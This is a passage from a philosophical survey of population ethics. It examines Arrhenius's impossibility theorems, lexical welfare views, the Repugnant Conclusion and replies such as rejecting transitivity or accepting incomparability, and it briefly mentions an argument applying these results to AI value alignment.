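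Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof of the sixth theorem but doesn't say which step is wrong. It is line 12 of Lemma 1.3 in the 2011 paper. There Arrhenius chooses numbers of excellent and terrible lives that satisfy Weak Quality Addition for a background X, and then uses the same numbers for X plus a further group of excellent lives. The condition does not guarantee that those numbers work for the larger background. Choosing them for the larger background from the start would not help, because the size of the further group depends on the number of terrible lives chosen.

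The same dependence is explicit in Thomas's own proof, where the background in lines 6 and 8 includes h people at 100, and h grows with m. To get a contradiction, we have to fix the number of terrible lives before the background. Elliott Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021), therefore strengthens Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of terrible lives such that, for every background, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living.

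With Arrhenius's weaker wording, the five conditions may still conflict, but this argument doesn't show that they do. Thornley's stronger wording fixes this and is only slightly harder to accept. To accept Arrhenius's wording and reject Thornley's, one would have to think that even for a trillion terrible lives, there is some background population to which adding them, along with enough lives barely worth living, is neither worse than nor equal to adding excellent lives.

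### Are welfare levels fine-grained?

Both chains of slight trades assume finite fine-grainedness, which means that one can get from any welfare level down to any lower one in a finite number of slight steps. Arrhenius thinks it improbable that there is always a life with welfare between that of any two others, however close they are, and infers that there are probably only finitely many levels between any two. He adds that if he is wrong, we can pick out a series of levels spaced as closely as we like and prove the theorem for those.

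Carlson shows that neither argument succeeds. Suppose we represent welfare by a pair of numbers (h, l), where h measures higher goods, such as love or autonomy, and l measures lower goods, such as mild pleasure. A life with a larger h always has higher welfare, and l only breaks ties. If h and l are whole numbers, every level has a nearest neighbour, but infinitely many levels lie between (1, 1) and (2, 1). If they are real numbers, there is always another level between any two, but any finite series from (2, 1) to (1, 1) has a step at which h changes. If differences are slight only when h stays the same, no number of slight losses adds up to the loss of a higher good. Philosophers call views of this kind lexical, or non-Archimedean.

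An example from Roger Crisp, which Thornley discusses, makes such views attractive. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, or the life of an oyster, which contains only mild sensual pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day seems to make the oyster's life better by the same small amount, yet many people think it never becomes as good as Haydn's.

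We can rank populations by adding up h and l separately and comparing the totals in the same way, with l again only breaking ties. Thornley calls this Lexical Totalism. Carlson and Thomas independently noticed that a view of this kind satisfies all five conditions, even with the stronger Weak Quality Addition. Let excellent lives have a positive h, terrible lives a negative h, and lives barely worth living an h of zero:

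- Egalitarian Dominance and Weak Non-Sadism hold because more welfare is always better.
- Weak Quality Addition holds because excellent lives raise the total of h, while terrible lives lower it and lives barely worth living leave it unchanged.
- General Non-Extreme Priority holds because a slight loss lowers only l, while lifting even one person to an excellent life raises h.
- Non-Elitism holds because the better-off person loses only some l. If that person falls from (1, 5) to (1, 4) and someone else rises from (0, 9) to (1, 4), the total of h increases by 1.

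Lexical Totalism also satisfies the conditions of the first, fourth and fifth theorems. It violates Inequality Aversion, which the second and third use, but Carlson argues that this condition is then no longer compelling. Inequality Aversion implies that giving everyone in a large enough population one more second of mild pleasure is at least as good as raising many of them to the best life imaginable. Arrhenius defended the condition by deriving it from Non-Elitism, but the derivation is another chain of slight steps.

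Whether welfare has such gaps is harder to say. Love, autonomy and knowledge all seem to come in degrees, and a life with slightly less of any one of them seems only slightly worse. Carlson replies that an excellent life may need a combination of many goods, none of which is superior on its own, and that adding a new kind of good may never be a slight improvement. But adding a single minute of friendship to a life of mere pleasure looks like a slight improvement. Thornley mentions another reply, from Jacob Nebel, that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all, not how meaningful it is. The boundary would be vague, but so are the boundaries in many moral principles. These replies are sketchy, but they show that finite fine-grainedness is a substantive claim about welfare, which an impossibility theorem cannot simply assume.

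### What lexical views cost

Thornley leaves open what welfare is like and argues that, even if no loss of a higher good is slight, the probability of losing it can increase slightly. He replaces Non-Elitism with a risky version. It says that some increase in one person's risk of falling to the next level down is so tiny that, whatever the person's risk was before, lifting enough worse-off people to that lower level makes up for it. The increase could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a coin with that chance of landing heads had been flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³.

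Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that lifting five people makes up for raising the one person's risk of falling by one in a thousand. After a thousand such trades, 5,000 people have gained and the one person is certain to fall. By transitivity, lifting 5,000 people makes up for that certain loss, even if the one person loses autonomy and the others gain only some mild pleasure. This restores Non-Elitism across the gap. Thornley treats General Non-Extreme Priority in the same way, and the sixth theorem's proof then works for options with uncertain outcomes. He amends the other five theorems similarly.

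Lexical Totalism still gives a consistent ranking of populations. But its defenders must now say that at some point a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ increase in one person's risk of losing a higher good outweighs any amount of mild pleasure for any number of others. Ignoring risks below a certain threshold does not avoid this, because someone who does so can accept the early trades but must refuse a later one, even though it increases the risk by the same amount. Since we never know exactly which population an action will bring about, this problem affects every actual choice.

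Calvin Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, grants that lexical views escape Arrhenius's theorem when outcomes are certain, but argues that they are implausible even then. He imagines a series of lives containing only pain. The first is long and agonizing, the last is one second of barely noticeable pain, and each is half a second shorter or very slightly less painful than the one before. If no number of the mildest lives is as bad as enough of the worst, then the series must contain two neighbouring lives where no number of the milder one is worse than even one of the other. Baker finds it incredible that ten billion lives might not be worse than one life that is almost the same as each of them.

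A defender could treat only good lives lexically, so that enough slightly bad lives are worse than any number of terrible ones. Baker shows that this leads to what he calls the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion:

1. Some number of excellent lives, say t, is better than any number of lives barely worth living.
2. Enough lives barely worth living outweigh any number of slightly bad lives, so t excellent lives do too.
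3. Any number of terrible lives is less bad than some number of slightly bad lives.
4. So t excellent lives outweigh any number of terrible lives.

One can block the argument by denying that lives barely worth living ever outweigh even one slightly bad life. Baker thinks this denial is poorly motivated for someone who believes that each life barely worth living makes the world better, but he expects many defenders of lexical views to choose it.

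Lexical Totalism treats good and bad lives alike, so it avoids the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion but has to accept a sharp break in the series of pains. A defender can insist that some change in pain is not slight, but this is less convincing than the same claim about autonomy or love, since nothing new seems to enter or leave a life when its pain becomes very slightly less intense. Whether or not this reply succeeds, Lexical Totalism also implies that a population of one excellent life and ten trillion slightly bad ones is good, because the total of h is positive.

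## Which ways out are there, and what does each cost?

Lexical views escape the sixth theorem by denying finite fine-grainedness. Someone who finds the implications of these views too hard to accept must instead give up transitivity or one of the theorem's other conditions. Philosophers have defended nearly all of these options.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Torbjörn Tännsjö defended the most direct response in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002). He thinks we misjudge what a life barely worth living is like. In his view even fortunate people spend their lives only slightly above or below the neutral level, so the huge population might consist of people who live much as we do. That makes the conclusion less grim, but someone who agrees could still think that ten billion lives far better than ours would be better than any number of lives like ours. Michael Huemer,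 another defender, adds that people have a poor grasp of very large numbers, which gives us some reason to distrust our reaction.

In 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö, Ng, Greaves and John Broome. They agreed that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They did not claim that the conclusion is true. Some readers fairly objected that signatures do not settle philosophical questions, but the signatories also gave arguments.

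Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that the theories thought to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion do not avoid it. The usual definitions leave out cases in which some other group exists whatever we choose. Suppose that 1,000 people live at −100, and we can add either 10 people at 100 or 1,000 people at 1. The first addition raises the average to about −98 and the second to −49.5, so even the average view favors adding the lives barely worth living. Variable-value theories, such as theory X', have a similar problem. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) combined two leading theories of this kind with a very weak instance of the Mere Addition Principle and plausible figures for the number and welfare of people across all times. Both theories then came out close to the total view.

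Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, shows that a version of the conclusion also follows from very minimal principles about what is good for an individual (prudence), combined with Pareto principles, on which what is better for each person is better overall.

People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion often hope to stop there and reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Tomi Francis argues that they cannot, in *Repugnance without Mere Addition*, which appeared in *Economics and Philosophy* in November 2026. Suppose that 103,000[1] is better than 10[100]. Now let 1,000 of the people at 1 fall to −100 while the other 102,000 rise to 2. On the total view this is an improvement, from 103,000 to 104,000. Any ranking that satisfies General Non-Extreme Priority and General Non-Elitism must also approve of such a change if the group that rises is large enough:

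1. Lifting enough people from 1 to 100 makes up for the fall of the 1,000.
2. The people now at 100 can then come down to 2, if enough others rise from 1 to 2.

The result contains 1,000 terrible lives and is still better than the excellent population. Francis infers that if the Very Repugnant Conclusion is harder to believe than the original Repugnant Conclusion, the problem must be with the principles for comparing same-size populations or with finite fine-grainedness. He keeps all of these and accepts a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. But someone who is certain that the Very Repugnant Conclusion is false could equally use the argument to reject the first step.

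### Letting good lives make things worse

Another response is to deny the Mere Addition Principle. Besides objecting to the inequality, one might say that adding enough lives barely worth living turns a world where everyone flourishes into one where hardly anyone does. This response is attractive because it seems to confine the problem to cases where the number of people varies, so we can keep our principles about a fixed number of people. However, it leads to some kind of sadistic result.

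The sixth theorem seems to make that consequence unacceptable. Its condition of Weak Non-Sadism requires only that adding people with positive welfare is always at least as good as adding, say, a trillion tortured lives. Francis argues that someone who denies the Mere Addition Principle has good reason to reject even this condition. Let A be an excellent population with a trillion happy people for each tortured one. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, this person must think that adding enough lives barely worth living makes A worse than some population Z in which every life is barely worth living. If we add the trillion tortured lives to A instead, almost everyone still has an excellent life, and the result may well not be worse than Z. In that case, adding the lives barely worth living is not at least as good as adding the tortured ones.

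The condition is therefore compelling mainly to people who already believe that adding good lives does no harm. Francis replaces it with one that does not depend on this belief, and proves that no ranking satisfies all six of these conditions:

- **Finite Fine-Grainedness.**
- **Acyclicity:** no chain of populations, each worse than the next, leads back to its starting point.
- **Additive Anti-Repugnance:** some number of excellent lives is always a better addition than some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living, whatever the background population.
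- **Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism:** some population of terrible lives is, on its own, worse than any population in which everyone has positive welfare.
- **General Non-Elitism:** the sixth theorem's Non-Elitism, but for any background population and with "better" in place of "at least as good".
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** as in the sixth theorem, again with "better".

He calls this the Additive Impossibility Result. The proof goes round in a circle, and each population in it is better than the one above. The numbers here are again only for illustration:

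| Line | Population | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307,000[1] | Starting point |
| 2 | 304,000[2] + 3,000[−100] | Enough people rise from 1 to 2 to make up for 3,000 falling to −100 |
| 3 | 10[100] + 2,000[−100] | Additive Anti-Repugnance, with 2,000[−100] as the background |
| 4 | 2,010[−99] | General Non-Elitism, used many times |
| 5 | 307,000[1] | Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism |

Line 5 is the same as line 1, which contradicts Acyclicity. The move to line 4 is the hardest to believe when viewed as a single step, because ten people fall from excellent lives into torment so that 2,000 others suffer slightly less. As in the sixth theorem, the move is made up of many slight losses, each accompanied by gains for many people who are worse off.

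Only two of the conditions compare populations of different sizes, and neither implies that adding good lives is harmless. Critical-level theories violate Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism because they can rank a world of torment above one in which every life is worth living. Francis thinks this is enough reason to reject them.

The average view violates Additive Anti-Repugnance instead. An averagist might reply that this is harmless because the view still avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion. Francis answers with an example in which humanity could have either an excellent future or a much larger drab one, and some aliens will live in a distant part of the universe whatever we do. It would be strange if learning about the aliens could make the drab future the better one. This seems right to me only as far as our choice doesn't affect the aliens' lives, and that condition holds in the average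 view's bad cases, where neither addition helps the tormented people in the background.

### Refusing to trade suffering for happiness

Knutsson (2024) also objects to the step in which some people fall into torment while others gain. He holds that one person's happiness can never make up for another's suffering, so he rejects Non-Extreme Priority in all its forms. This lets him escape the last four of Arrhenius's six theorems. He sets aside the first two, which compare only higher and lower levels of positive welfare, because he thinks positive welfare does not exist.

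One can share his view of suffering without going that far. Knutsson recommends a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. If total positive welfare breaks the ties, the ranking implies the Repugnant Conclusion but not the Very Repugnant Conclusion, although Francis's argument links the two.

The drawback is that the slightest suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. A trillion excellent lives and one life at −1 would together be worse than no lives. Knutsson accepts this, and says that the best possible population size is zero. He quotes Christoph Fehige, who compares a life with all its preferences satisfied to a barrel full to the rim. Taking out one glass of water leaves the barrel slightly less full, and nothing could have made it more than full. The comparison explains the view well, but it will persuade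 only those who already think that happiness is only the absence of something bad.

A more moderate version says that happiness can make up for mild suffering but not for torment. But a series of slight steps leads from a mildly bad life to a terrible one, so somewhere in the series there must be a slight worsening for one person that no number of people rising to excellent lives can make up for. Thornley's argument about risk makes this harder still to accept, since even a tiny increase in the probability of such a worsening would have to outweigh all those gains.

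Knutsson also suspects that people who find population ethics unsolved are more likely to publish on it, which would make their agreement on the adequacy conditions weak evidence. This is a reasonable warning against claims that everyone accepts a condition, but it does not make the implications of his view easier to believe for people who do accept the condition.

### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels accept the individual comparisons but deny that "better than" is transitive. Temkin's main argument is that what matters in comparing two outcomes can depend on which two they are. If one thing matters when we compare A with A+ and another when we compare A with Z, we have no reason to expect the results to form a single ranking.

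Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of comparatives. If X is heavier than Y, and Y is heavier than Z, then X is heavier than Z, and the same holds for "better". Francis observes that a sceptic can give up the word "better" and talk instead about which outcome we have most reason to hope for, from an impartial point of view. The meaning of those words doesn't seem to guarantee transitivity.

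Arrhenius has a reply that does not depend on the word. In his thesis he recast the theorems as claims about what one ought to choose. The idea is easy to see with three options:

- A = 10[100]
- A* = 10[101] + 990[1]
- Z = 1,000[3]

Suppose A, A* and Z are all available. It is wrong to choose A*, because Z has the same number of people, perfect equality and more welfare. If it is wrong to choose A*, it is wrong to choose A, because in A* the original people are better off and the others have lives worth living. And if it is wrong to choose A, it is wrong to choose Z, because Z contains only lives barely worth living. So every option is wrong, and the argument uses no claim about betterness or its transitivity.

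One could still say that these principles hold when there are only two options but not when there are three. This helps only to a limited extent, because Stewart shows in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* that the Mere Addition Paradox still arises in a general theory of choice if choices satisfy Path Independence. Path Independence requires that dividing the options into groups, choosing from each group and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from all the options at once.

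Cyclic preferences also expose a person to money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave the person worse off. Someone who prefers A* to A, Z to A* and A to Z would pay a little to exchange A for A*, a little more to exchange A* for Z, and a little more to get A back. Some money pumps work even on people who foresee every trade. According to Francis, the only way to avoid such pumps is to let preferences depend on more than the options that remain open. But then a theory that normally ranks A above Z will sometimes require a person to bring about Z, so giving up transitivity does not fully avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

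### Accepting incomparability

Giving up completeness is a smaller concession, and it does block five of the eight steps in the proof of the 2000 theorem. But a year earlier Arrhenius had already published a theorem that does without completeness. It uses Egalitarian Dominance, Non-Sadism and Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, together with two further conditions:

- **Quality Addition:** there is a population of excellent lives whose addition is always at least as good as the addition of any number of lives barely worth living.
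- **Minimal Inequality Aversion:** essentially the Inequality Aversion of the second and third theorems.

Each population below is at least as good as the next, and line 3 is better than line 4:

| Line | Population | Why it is at least as good as the next line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15[100] + 1[−1] | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| 2 | 10[100] + 6[3] | Quality Addition, with 6[3] as the background |
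| 3 | 1,515[3] | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 4 | 1,515[2] | Minimal Inequality Aversion |
| 5 | 15[100] + 1,500[1] | Non-Sadism, which leads back to line 1 |

By transitivity, line 1 is better than itself. Someone who believes in incomparability must therefore reject some of the conditions as stated and explain why these populations are incomparable.

Parfit tried to do this in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). He returned to his old idea that populations, like writers, may be only roughly comparable, and now traced the roughness to conflicts between values, such as the quality of the best things in people's lives and the quantity of welfare. He proposed that these conflicts may leave two populations at most "imprecisely" equal. In a series from excellent lives to lives barely worth living, each population might then be imprecisely as good as the one before, but the first could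 still be better than the last.

The proposal is least convincing where the steps are small. In one of Parfit's cases, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99 while everyone else rises from 95 to 99. Parfit had to deny that this is an improvement. He admitted that the denial was implausible, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe. Arrhenius replies that the worse-off may gain more of the best things in life than the better-off lose, so it is not clear that any values conflict. He also thinks that the imprecision should eventually disappear as more people gain.

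Arrhenius's other objection uses Parfit's Roller-Coaster Z, a population whose lives contain all the best things but so much suffering that they are barely worth living. Sixty splendid years followed by twenty horrible ones might be such a life. Moving from excellent lives to these involves no loss of quality in the best things, so Parfit's explanation does not apply. One also cannot accept the Repugnant Conclusion for Roller-Coaster Z but reject it for a population living on potatoes and Muzak. If everyone in the drab population is slightly better off than everyone in an equally large Roller-Coaster Z, the drab one is better by Egalitarian Dominance. A defender could answer that two such different lives are themselves only imprecisely comparable. Arrhenius finds it hard to believe that this is always so, since one can make the roller-coaster life worse by adding suffering until it is barely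 worth living.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues from the 2000 theorem that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate doctors' time, should leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to different rankings, rather than have an objective that ranks every pair. He also proves that at least two links in such a cycle must be left unranked. In the table above, if we give up only the claim that line 4 is at least as good as line 5, the other links still imply that line 5 is better than line 4. When a pair is unranked, the system still needs some way to decide, such as asking a human.

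A more drastic response is to deny that there are any moral truths for a population axiology to capture. Francis considers this an overreaction, since it is better to reject one of his six conditions than all of them.
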